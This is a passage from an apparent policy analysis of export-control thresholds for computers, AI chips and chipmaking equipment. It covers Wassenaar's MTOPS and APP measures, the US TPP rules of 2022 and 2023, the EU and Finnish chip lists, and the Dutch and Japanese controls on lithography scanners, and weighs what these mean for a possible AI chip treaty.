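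GAO and the Commerce Department were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether a Chinese buyer could get a powerful computer from a non-American source, while Commerce asked whether the buyer could get one from any source, including the resellers through which American companies were selling their computers worldwide. Under Commerce's test, a leading state's own sales can push a limit up even if the lagging state's industry has made no progress.

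The new limits suited American exporters. The government issued 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and only 42 in 1997, although GAO cautioned that other factors may have contributed. About 85% of the high-performance computers exported between January 1996 and September 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, so the change eased controls on most of the machines that American firms were selling. This fits the prediction that governments favour limits that spare their main products.

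The relaxation also caused a backlash. After seventeen computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress required exporters to give notice before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia or similar destinations. It also required the president to report to Congress before raising the limit for those countries. That requirement can delay a limit even after every government has accepted it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the broader group that took over CoCom's role in 1996, agreed to a higher computer limit in December 2009. The president's report went to Congress only in February 2011, according to the US rule reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

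### Adjusted peak performance

By then Wassenaar had also replaced MTOPS. The United States and Japan proposed its successor, adjusted peak performance (APP), in 2005, and all the other members accepted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the American reasons. The old formula rated clusters of cheap, ordinary processors as highly as specialised vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. It also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which could overstate a cheap processor's scientific usefulness by a factor of two.

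The new measure counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the peak speed of each processor in the computer, in trillions of these operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

A committee of American industry and government representatives had developed the formula, which benefited American makers of ordinary processors. It was less favorable to the few companies that still built vector machines, such as Cray in the United States and NEC in Japan. The two governments that proposed APP thus kept controls on some of their own most advanced products. This probably cost them little, because hardly any competitors outside the group could take the sales.

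Wassenaar set the first limit at 0.75 WT, partly because Chinese institutions had already built large clusters from ordinary processors. Entry 4A003, as published by the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, gives the current limit as 70 WT, which is about 93 times as high.

| Year agreed or adopted | Limit | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 Mflops | United States and Japan |
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | United States and Japan |
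| 1993 | 1,500 MTOPS | United States and Japan |
| 1996 | 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS, by destination and buyer | United States |
| 2005 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar |
| Current | 70 WT | Wassenaar |

The rules for which processors to count matter as much as the formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates scores for two computers built from the same type of AMD processor. The first is a cluster of four-processor servers connected by Ethernet. Exporters had to rate only a single server, so the cluster scored 0.00624 WT, below the limit of 0.75 WT, however many servers it contained. The second is a Cray XT3, whose processors communicate over a network designed by Cray. Exporters had to count all of its processors, so it crossed the limit at 481 processors, and a machine with 4,096 scored 6.39 WT.

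The guide treats InfiniBand, now commonly used to connect AI servers, the same way as Ethernet. A treaty that copied this rule would miss many of the largest AI clusters unless it also had an aggregate threshold.

APP also ranks chips in a very different order from TPP, the measure in the US chip rules. AMD (2026) gives an APP of 5.391 WT for its EPYC 9965, a general-purpose server processor. Dividing by the 0.3 weight gives about 18 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and multiplying that by 64 bits gives a TPP of about 1,150. The next table compares the processor with two Nvidia accelerators, using commonly quoted 64-bit speeds and the same weight.

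| Chip | 64-bit operations per second | APP | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 70 WT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9965 | 18 trillion | 5.4 WT | 1,150 | 13 |
| H100 | 67 trillion | 20 WT | 15,840 | 4 |
| B300 | 1.3 trillion | 0.4 WT | 54,000 | About 180 |

The last column assumes that a special-purpose network connects the chips, so that their scores can be added together. The B300 is 47 times as powerful as the EPYC by TPP, but the EPYC is about 14 times as powerful as the B300 by APP, because Nvidia gave the B300 very little 64-bit hardware. An accelerator with no 64-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero.

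A treaty based on APP would therefore bind states with large scientific supercomputers and exempt much of the computing used for AI. Both leading and lagging states could escape it by building accelerators that handle only short numbers, which many AI developers want anyway. TPP again counts the short-number arithmetic that AI mostly uses and that American officials removed from the computer limit in 2006. Negotiators who agreed on "a performance threshold" would settle very little until they also agreed on how to measure performance.

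### Conditions that a treaty with China would lack

The US–Japan arrangement worked partly because two governments could speak for almost all the producers. This is still partly true for accelerators. But in 1984 the two producing countries were allies, and the buyers they worried about had no say in the limit, whereas in an AI treaty the two main producers would be rivals.

CoCom's members also had a common adversary outside the group. They gave up some sales to the Soviet bloc, but nobody asked them to limit or declare the computers they used themselves. Their agreement loosened as the threat receded. The Europeans who met the 1990 delegation no longer believed the Warsaw Pact might invade, and many of them wanted to sell to Eastern Europe. CoCom ended in 1994. Wassenaar admitted Russia as a member, and disputes within the group have deadlocked it since 2022.

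A limit designed for export controls would also be a poor fit for a treaty that includes the rival. An exporting state has little reason to control what its adversary can already make or buy, so it sets the limit just above that level, as Wassenaar did in 2005 when it took account of China's clusters. A treaty with the same threshold would exempt everything the rival had built, so the United States would have little reason to sign.

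The computer controls also offer some discouraging evidence about inspection. From 1998, US law required officials to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to China, Russia or similar destinations. China had refused such visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. Britain, France and Germany did not let American officials check computers on their territory either, but they did the checks themselves and passed on the results. A successful visit usually established only that the computer was still there. Finding out what it was computing would have required experts to go through its internal records, which GAO considered possible but costly and intrusive.

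## The US AI chip threshold, Wassenaar and the lists of US allies

In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, introduced the first export threshold written for AI chips. Its allies mostly followed two or three years later, with a higher threshold and without singling out China. European officials attribute part of the delay to Russia, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and can block any new control the group considers. The wording of the allies' own lists suggests that there were other causes too.

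### The test of October 2022

The American rule required a licence to send a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, scores about 4,990 and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so officials evidently picked thresholds that would just cover it.

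Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. The second condition also exempted gaming cards without naming them. The RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched the same month, scores above 4,800 but has no fast link to other cards.

A chip was exempt if it missed even one condition, and link speed is easy to reduce. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 that did AI arithmetic just as fast but had its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then turned the H100 into the H800 in much the same way. Slower links make training less efficient, but good software can hide much of the delay. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

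### The test of October 2023

A year after the first rule, the United States dropped the condition on link speed. A TPP of 4,800 was then enough by itself to restrict a chip, which brought in the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090. The same revision introduced the density limit of 5.92 for smaller data-centre chips. The new rule applied to China and more than forty other countries, and to companies headquartered in them. Nvidia responded to the gaming-card limit with the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700.

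The rule also created a lower tier for data-centre chips. Exporters had to notify the government before sending one of these to China, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. A chip fell into the lower tier in either of two ways:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia designed three chips for China that narrowly missed both tiers. The figures below come from commonly quoted speeds and chip areas.

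| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limits it narrowly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20's TPP is just over 1% below the limit of 2,400. The rules no longer counted link speed and had never counted memory, so Nvidia could give the chip the H100's fast links and slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100 has. This makes it much better at generating text than you would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth needed a licence. By July they had promised to grant the licences, and the government has since made the much faster H200 eligible for them too.

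A treaty threshold would give engineers more warning, since governments would probably publish it well before it took effect. The A800 opened a gap in the US threshold within a month, and the United States took a year to close it, even though it could act alone. Treaty parties would have to agree on a correction while at least one of them was benefiting from the gap.

The 2022 threshold fits poorly with the prediction that governments favour thresholds that spare their own main products. It covered the best American chips and almost no foreign ones, at a time when China accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Washington wanted to slow the Chinese military's use of AI, and it had little reason to fear that a foreign competitor would quickly take over the sales. The prediction should therefore allow that a government may sacrifice its own firms' exports if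 those firms dominate the market and it cares enough about denying the product to a rival.

### Consensus in Wassenaar

The usual way to make such a control international would have been to propose it to Wassenaar, whose members normally revise their lists once a year, at a December plenary. All 42 member states must agree to a new entry. Each government then writes the entry into its own law and decides which licences to grant. The lists do not name target countries. Even if Wassenaar had copied the American threshold, its members would have had to require licences for sales to China but could have granted them all.

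The membership is also an odd fit for AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists Russia as a member alongside the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Neither China nor Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a member.

Agreement has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The memorandum attached to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) notes that Wassenaar and similar groups made few changes to their lists in 2024 and attributes this to Russia's behaviour.

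At the December 2025 plenary, Wassenaar members still updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The announced changes do not include AI chips. The next plenary, the group's thirtieth-anniversary meeting, is due in Vienna in December 2026.

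Russia still joins in Wassenaar agreements on cameras and parachutes, but agreement has stalled on the new technologies that Western governments most wanted to add. Wassenaar's negotiations are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to know whether any government formally proposed the American chip threshold, or who objected if one did. The claim that Russia blocked the new controls rests mainly on statements by Western governments and on their later adoption of many of those controls outside Wassenaar.

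### National lists and "Wassenaar minus one"

The first of these routes was national law. Spain published its own list of additional controls in 2023, and Britain, France, Canada, Italy and others followed in 2024. Most lists covered quantum computers and the tools or know-how for making advanced chips. People in the field call this approach "Wassenaar minus one" because each government adopts at home what Wassenaar's members might have adopted together without Russia.

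This approach preserves Wassenaar for everything its members can still agree on, while exporters in different countries face roughly the same definitions. But states act at different times, and some have no legal power to control goods that an international group has not listed. Russia might also stop cooperating on the rest of the list. The alternative would be a new, smaller group of the states that produce the technology, but that would take longer to set up, and states outside it could dismiss it as a cartel.

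In September 2024 the United States introduced new controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and related technology, but let exporters send the newly listed goods without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This offers some support for the prediction that importing states care mainly about access, because the reward for matching American rules was easier trade. But the exception did not cover AI chips above the 4,800 threshold, so it gave allies no direct incentive to adopt that threshold.

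A few allies controlled AI chips anyway. Britain's list prohibited unlicensed exports "to any destination" (UK government, 2024). One entry controls high-end chips most suitable for AI training, according to *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (Export Control Joint Unit, 2025). The government changed the entry's technical parameters in 2025.

According to Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual use export control lists*, Britain replaced its separate entries from 16 December 2025 with ones aligned with the EU's, partly to avoid different rules in Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The change moved Britain's text away from the American one.

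Finland's control list, available as Edilex's *Kansallinen valvontaluettelo* (2024), takes its structure from the American rule of October 2022. It covers chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, compared with 4,800 in the American rule, and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The chips listed include graphics processors and Google-style tensor processors. The list took effect in September 2024, almost a year after the United States had abandoned the link-speed test. Nvidia's H800, designed to avoid the 2022 American rule, would also escape the Finnish one because its link speed is below 600 gigabytes per second.

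The Finnish definition of bit length differs as well. It uses the longest number going into or coming out of an operation, while the current American definition uses only the numbers being multiplied. The A100, one of the most common AI chips ever made, multiplies 16-bit numbers but can add up the products in 32 bits. On a literal reading of the Edilex text, its score doubles from about 4,990 to about 10,000, well over the Finnish threshold. Two governments that both adopted "6,000 TPP" could therefore disagree about whether to cover the A100.

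National lists can also spread within the EU. Under the EU's export-control regulation, each member state notifies its list to the others, and any of them may then require licences for the same goods. But few states seem to have used national lists for AI chips. Lester (2026) reports in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* that the July 2026 compilation contained lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Spanish list included chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, the Dutch list concentrated on chipmaking equipment, and only the Finnish list covered processors such as GPUs.

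### The EU's own threshold

By then the EU had adopted a chip threshold for all its members. The Commission normally updates the common list to match decisions by Wassenaar and the other groups. The regulation gives the Commission some discretion, however, because it refers to commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" those groups and does not explicitly require the groups to have changed their own lists first.

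In January 2024 the European Commission proposed uniform controls to replace the growing number of national ones. On 23 May 2025 the member states told it that they had all accepted further commitments, including as members of Wassenaar. The Commission treated this as sufficient and added the goods to the EU dual-use control list, even though Wassenaar had not listed them. In practice, agreement among the 27 EU governments replaced agreement among Wassenaar's 42 members. Cyprus, the only EU country outside Wassenaar, also accepted the commitments. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* calls the result a shift in export control policy.

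These additions are called the 500 series because of their numbering. The third character of an EU control number shows where the entry comes from. In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the first 0 for Wassenaar. A 5 in place of that 0 marks the new commitments, and Finland uses a 9 for its national entries.

The EU's chip threshold, entry 3A501.a.16, took effect on 15 November 2025. As published in the Official Journal of the European Union, it covered integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a TPP of 6,000 or more. The EU adopted the American formula, including the rules to count the highest score and ignore sparsity. But it set a different threshold and left out both the density test and the exemption for slower chips not meant for data centres. It also had no test of link speed.

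A mistake in the EU entry suggests that its drafters followed the American text closely. The entry gives two examples of chips that reach 6,000. The first performs 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which does give 6,000. The second performs 300 trillion at 16 bits, which gives only 4,800, the American threshold; it should have been 375 trillion. The American rule uses the same 300 trillion example, so someone probably updated one example and forgot the other. The A100 performs 312 trillion, so it would be controlled according to the example but not according to the formula.

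A second entry, 4A507, covered computers, electronic assemblies and components containing at least one such chip. It set no minimum for the computer as a whole. A server with a single H100 was therefore on the list. A cluster of 10,000 A100s was on it only if the cluster exceeded the much older limit on 64-bit performance in the same part of the list.

The next table compares the EU threshold with the two American ones, using commonly quoted speeds. The 2023 column shows which chips met the full threshold and leaves out the lower tier.

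| Chip | TPP | US test of 2022 | US test of 2023 | EU entry of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1,940 | No | Yes, by density | No |
| H20 | 2,370 | No | No | No |
| A800 | 4,990 | No | Yes | No |
| A100 | 4,990 | Yes | Yes | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,300 | No | Yes | No |
| L40S | 5,860 | No | Yes | No |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | No | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | No | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

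The difference between 4,800 and 6,000 matters mostly for older and smaller chips, because Nvidia's current main data-centre accelerators are far above both. Most versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B fall between the two numbers. This doesn't matter for an EU export control, since nobody is shipping Huawei's chips from Europe to China, but a treaty threshold of 6,000 could exempt hundreds of thousands of them.

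The EU threshold may already have covered some consumer products. The RTX 5090, a gaming card that went on sale in January 2025, is above 6,000. Without an exemption for gaming cards, a European shop would have needed an export authorisation to send one to a customer in India.

The other large difference is in the destinations covered. The American threshold applies to particular countries and to companies based in them, although later rules have added several importing states. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a company that sells export-control software, points out that the EU requires an authorisation to export listed goods to any destination outside its customs territory. For most listed goods, a general authorisation makes exports to close partners such as the United States and Japan almost automatic. National authorities decide on exports to other destinations,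 so the same chip might get a licence for China in one member state but not in another.

The EU revised its chip controls after a year. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was adding more advanced computing chips and assemblies, again based partly on extra commitments by member states within Wassenaar. The update, Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026. According to AEB, it expanded the list of integrated circuits under 3A501, a 500-series entry and therefore outside the Wassenaar consensus.

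This differs from the computer limits of the 1990s, which manufacturers pushed governments to raise. One likely reason is that Europe has few accelerator manufacturers.

Finland had two overlapping thresholds. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* (2025) explains that the European and national entries for AI chips differ, and that exporters must use the national entry when only that one applies. On 5 November 2026, the government sent parliament a proposal to remove overlaps with EU rules, according to the ministry's *Export Control News* (2026).

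### How much Russia's veto explains

If Russia had been the main obstacle, the other Wassenaar members would probably have adopted the American chip threshold once they found a way around Russia. They did roughly that with quantum computers. The Finnish list of 2024 and the EU list of 2025 divide quantum computers into the same eight bands by size and error rate, starting at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Both lists also use 4.5 kelvin to define chips made for extreme cold. This agreement suggests that governments had settled the wording with each other.

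They had not done so for AI chips. Finland kept the link-speed test, the EU left it out, and neither used 4,800. Timing may explain part of this, since the two lists are more than a year apart and Britain changed its own parameters in between. The Finnish threshold appeared 23 months after the American rule it resembles, and the EU's appeared 25 months after the American rule that dropped link speed, so allies may have been copying with a delay of about two years. But a delay would not explain why neither list used 4,800, because both American rules did.

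Japan and the Netherlands, both Wassenaar members, introduced their own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023 without waiting for Russia to agree. Russia's veto prevented a common list, but governments still acted on their own when the United States pressed them hard enough.

The United States had less need to press its allies on AI chips, because its foreign direct product rule extends its controls to chips made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC relies on American tools and design software, so the rule covers nearly every advanced accelerator outside China, wherever the designer is based. The rule also covers re-exports, so a Finnish reseller that wanted to send an H100 to China already needed an American licence before Finland had any control of its own. An entry on Finland's own control list mainly lets Finnish customs officers stop the shipment under Finnish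 law.

Most allies also had nothing to protect or restrict. The best-known European accelerator company was Britain's Graphcore, which the Japanese group SoftBank bought in 2024. Its fastest chip, the Bow, was advertised at 350 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 5,600, which is above the American threshold and below the European one. This would fit the prediction that governments spare their own products, but there is no evidence that the Bow influenced the European threshold, and Graphcore had cut back its Chinese business in 2023. It seems at least as likely that governments wanted to leave out the fastest gaming cards of the time, or just to allow for faster hardware.

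Europe's reluctance to target China shows more in the form of its controls than in the chip threshold itself. A list that applies to all destinations lets a government restrict sales to China without saying so, and lets another government with the same list approve them. European officials are more outspoken when a large exporter is at risk. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the bloc's controls as "effective" and insisted that there was "no leakage". He was responding to an American bill that could hurt the Dutch equipment maker ASML. The chip threshold has not caused a comparable public dispute, probably because it costs European companies so little.

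Russia's veto therefore explains why the allies used national lists and the 500 series, and probably some of the delay. It does not explain well why they chose 6,000 over 4,800 or left the treatment of China to each government. The reach of American law and the lack of local producers seem to matter more, since they made a national threshold easy to adopt and not very urgent. It is impossible to be sure, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine when the United States proposed its first threshold, so Wassenaar could never have considered an AI chip threshold under normal conditions.

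The name "Wassenaar minus one" probably exaggerates how much the members other than Russia agree. At least 28 of them control high-end AI chips: the United States, Britain and the 26 EU members of Wassenaar. Some of the other 13 may do so too, but they include India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa, whose interests in AI chips differ from those of the United States.

The EU accepted the American formula for TPP almost word for word, although it had no part in designing it and could have asked for one that accounted for memory or link speed. Negotiators might therefore find TPP a convenient starting point, at least among allies. But the EU's threshold of 6,000 is weak evidence of what its members would accept in a treaty, where that threshold would cover most of the accelerators in European data centres.

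The way Western governments got round Russia would not work with China either. They could leave Russia out because they were not trying to control Russian chips, and because Russian companies had no advanced accelerators to sell in competition with Western ones. If China objected to a treaty threshold, the other states could still agree on one among themselves, but it would be another export control and would not limit Chinese computing.

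## Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

Dutch and Japanese export controls on chipmaking equipment cover machines, not AI chips, so they contain no TPP threshold. They are still relevant to a common chip threshold because both countries lead in one part of the supply chain and set their own technical limits under US pressure. The most important Dutch limit was a single number, and less than seven weeks after it took effect, Washington published a rule with a stricter one.

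### The January 2023 understanding

The American rules of October 2022 restricted chipmaking equipment as well as AI chips. They were meant to stop Chinese-owned factories from making advanced memory chips and logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or better. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the rules listed 11 types of machine that Chinese factories could get only from American firms.

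The United States could slow Chinese chipmaking by itself for a while. But Dutch and Japanese firms had the skills to develop replacements for American machines, and the chance to sell to China without American competition would have given them a reason to. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In that case, American firms would have lost their Chinese sales and gained stronger competitors, with almost no effect on China's military.

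Washington also wanted the allies to withhold machines that American firms did not make. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies sold over 99% of the world's lithography steppers and scanners, which print circuit patterns on chips.

The three governments met on 27 January 2023 and reached an agreement, which some officials preferred to call an understanding because details remained open. The Netherlands could restrict exports of ASML's scanners. It had stopped licensing the most advanced kind, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), for China in 2019. Immersion scanners, the next most advanced kind, were a harder question. They shine deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water to print finer features. Japan could restrict exports of Nikon's scanners and of the machines that process light-sensitive resist or make the masks that hold the circuit pattern, a field in which it led.

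The United States could point out that its own firms had given up sales first. In December 2022 it had also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, on a trade blacklist. This made it harder for a possible future competitor of ASML and Nikon to buy foreign parts, and CSIS thought it probably helped win over the allies.

The governments published no text of the agreement. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), Japan and the Netherlands reportedly feared Chinese retaliation, and for similar reasons planned to write their own rules instead of adopting the American ones. Without a published text, it is hard to know what they agreed about immersion scanners. CSIS inferred from earlier American proposals and from Dutch law that the agreement covered them as a class. A press report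 quoted by Mayer Brown said that the Netherlands would restrict "at least some" of them.

### The Dutch list of 2023

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced national controls in March 2023 in a *Letter to parliament on additional export control measures* (Schreinemacher, 2023). She wrote that semiconductors had great strategic importance for future military and civilian uses, according to WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023). ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (ASML, 2023) that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion scanners but expected no material effect.

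The Dutch *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) was published on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It covered six kinds of equipment and the related software and technology. Three were machines that deposit thin layers of material on a wafer, two were pellicles (the films that protect masks in EUV machines) and the equipment for making them, and one was lithography equipment.

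With Wassenaar deadlocked, the Dutch government used a provision of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. It argued in its explanatory note that the machines could contribute to advanced weapons, so officials needed to check in advance who would use them and for what.

The lithography entry had two main conditions. One was the smallest feature a scanner can print, which the order calculated with the standard formula:

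minimum feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Both rules calculate a scanner's minimum feature size by multiplying the wavelength of its light by K, a constant for the printing process, and dividing by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Wassenaar already controlled scanners with a minimum feature size of 45 nanometres or less, but it set K at 0.35. An ASML immersion scanner uses light of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35, so its calculated feature size was 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, and it was not controlled. The Dutch order kept the limit of 45 but set K at 0.25, the theoretical minimum for a single exposure. This reduced the same scanner's figure to about 36 nanometres, which met the condition. A scanner without the water film has an aperture of about 0.93 and a figure of 52 nanometres, so it remained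 exempt.

The Dutch government thus brought a whole class of machines under control without changing the threshold that people normally quote. Two states could agree on "45 nanometres" and mean quite different things by it, as they could with "6,000 TPP".

The other condition exempted many of the immersion scanners that the first one covered. It applied to overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of an earlier one. A chip has dozens of patterned layers, and making the most advanced chips with immersion scanners requires printing some layers in several passes, so small misalignments can ruin them. The order used "dedicated chuck overlay", which compares two patterns printed by the same machine. A scanner needed a licence if its overlay was 1.50 nanometres or less. A smaller number means a better machine, so the limit applied to values at or below it, unlike a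 chip threshold, which applies to higher values.

That limit covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*. The older NXT:1980Di has a commonly quoted overlay of 1.6 nanometres, so it fell outside the limit by about half the width of a silicon atom. Chip companies had already used machines of that generation to make 7-nanometre chips.

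The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) quotes Schreinemacher as saying that officials had drafted the order "as precisely as possible" to avoid unnecessary disruption. Officials expected only 24 licence applications at first, then 20 a year, and said the order covered a small part of the affected companies' product range. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% to 29% in 2023, partly because Chinese factories were buying while they could.

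The first prediction would lead you to expect a limit just above the machines that a country's main exporter most wants to sell. The Dutch limit fits this prediction, but that doesn't prove the Dutch chose it for ASML's sake, because a government worried only about the most capable machines might have chosen the same limit. The US government was not satisfied with it, according to a Reuters report relayed by Bits&Chips.

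### 1.50 or 2.40 nanometres

In October 2023 the United States added immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres to its own controls. No American company makes such scanners, so the new limit mattered only if American law applied to machines built in the Netherlands.

US export law normally covered a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value. For scanners in the new overlay band, the United States lowered that threshold to zero when the buyer planned to use the machine to make advanced logic chips. ASML builds its light sources in San Diego, so all its scanners contain some American parts. From November 2023, the company needed US permission to send an NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i to an advanced Chinese factory.

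The rule also exempted a machine from the zero-percent test if the exporting country had put it on its own control list. The Dutch government could therefore regain the power to decide on these exports by adopting the American threshold.

The Netherlands amended its export controls in September 2024. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, the same range that the American controls covered. ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export these machines, and described the change as technical.

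The table shows what each rule did, using ASML's commonly quoted overlay figures.

| Immersion scanner | Overlay (nm) | Dutch list, September 2023 | US rule, October 2023 | Dutch list, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 | Covered | Left to the Dutch | Covered |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 | Covered | Left to the Dutch | Covered |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 | Not covered | Covered for advanced Chinese factories | Covered |
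| Any above 2.40 | – | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The Dutch explanatory note does not mention the American rule. It justifies the controls on the grounds that scanners in the new band could also help to make chips with military uses. But the machines were no better than they had been in June 2023, when the government left them out of its controls. New evidence had emerged of what China could do with them, as Huawei launched a phone in August 2023 with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. That may have persuaded some Dutch officials, but it would not explain why the government took another year to act and then chose the American figure to the second decimal place.

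The Dutch adopted the threshold the United States wanted but kept control over how to apply it. American policy was to refuse nearly all applications from advanced Chinese-owned factories, while the Dutch examine each application separately. The Dutch order covers every destination outside the EU, including Chinese factories that make older chips and needed no American licence for these scanners. It therefore covers more sales than the American rule but may forbid fewer.

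Licensing decisions can also change while the threshold stays the same. The Dutch government partly revoked a licence for ASML's NXT:2050i and 2100i scanners around the end of 2023. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, ministers said they might allow an export, refuse it or revise an earlier decision.

This outcome supports the prediction that unequal states agree on a common threshold through pressure or compensation, and that the threshold ends up close to what the state with the least to lose wanted. American firms did not sell immersion scanners, so a stricter overlay limit cost them little directly. The Dutch could have held out, but ASML would then have still needed permission from the US government to export Dutch machines.

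States negotiating a chip treaty might also accept a threshold in exchange for having their own officials apply it. Britain, France and Germany accepted checks on powerful computers in the 1990s on similar terms, carrying out the checks themselves. This arrangement works less well between rivals. The United States could tolerate Dutch officials deciding which scanners to license, but it would be unlikely to let Chinese officials decide which Chinese chips to exempt from a treaty.

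The 1.50 limit also supports the prediction that a fixed number will not last, but for a different reason. Computer limits rose in the 1990s because American manufacturers pressed for the change, whereas the overlay limit became stricter because a government without a scanner industry pressed for it. Whether governments loosen or tighten a limit may therefore depend on whose firms lose sales because of it.

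The 2024 order also changed a second number, which received much less attention. One deposition entry had covered machines with a vessel designed for chemicals above 45 °C, and the order lowered that threshold to 30 °C. The change could matter a good deal to a company whose machine runs at 40 °C, but the explanatory note discusses only the scanners and some new code numbers.

Chinese buyers had seven months to order scanners between the January understanding and the first Dutch list, but the 2024 order took effect the day after publication. A treaty that needed ratification could not take effect that quickly, so a threshold on new chips or machines would probably set off a rush to buy before it applied.

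Later Dutch changes were less contentious. A new annex, published in Staatscourant (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025 and extended the controls to some measuring and inspection equipment. A further revision, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), followed in November, days after the EU added many national entries to its list.

### Japan's 23 items

Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, almost six weeks before the Dutch ones. They covered 23 items, from more stages of chipmaking than the Dutch list did.

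| Type of equipment | Items | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Removes residue from wafers between steps |
| Deposition | 11 | Adds thin layers of material |
| Annealing | 1 | Heats the wafer to repair or change a layer |
| Lithography | 4 | Prints circuit patterns, or supports the printing |
| Etching | 3 | Removes material to leave the pattern |
| Inspection | 1 | Finds defects in EUV masks |

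The list is long because Japan has many equipment makers that each lead in a narrow field, whereas ASML's scanners matter more than anything else the Netherlands exports. Tokyo Electron sells deposition, etching and resist-processing machines, Screen specialises in cleaning equipment, and Lasertec makes the inspection tools for EUV masks. With so many products on the list, Tokyo and Washington did not quarrel publicly over any single number.

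Nearly half the items are for deposition, where American firms are also strong. This fits the American aim of stopping allied companies from selling China substitutes for the machines it could no longer buy from the United States. Nikon's scanners mattered less commercially, since ASML sells far more of them. Mayer Brown cited a report that Japan would limit Nikon much as the Dutch planned to limit ASML, which would have kept either company from taking the other's Chinese customers.

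Many entries on such lists describe a machine more than they set a threshold. A Dutch entry from 2023, for example, covers equipment for growing silicon layers only if it has several vacuum chambers, at least one chamber for preparing the wafer's surface, and a working temperature of 685 °C or lower. A chip treaty that relied on descriptions like these would need engineers in the negotiations, and each side's engineers would have many small details to dispute.

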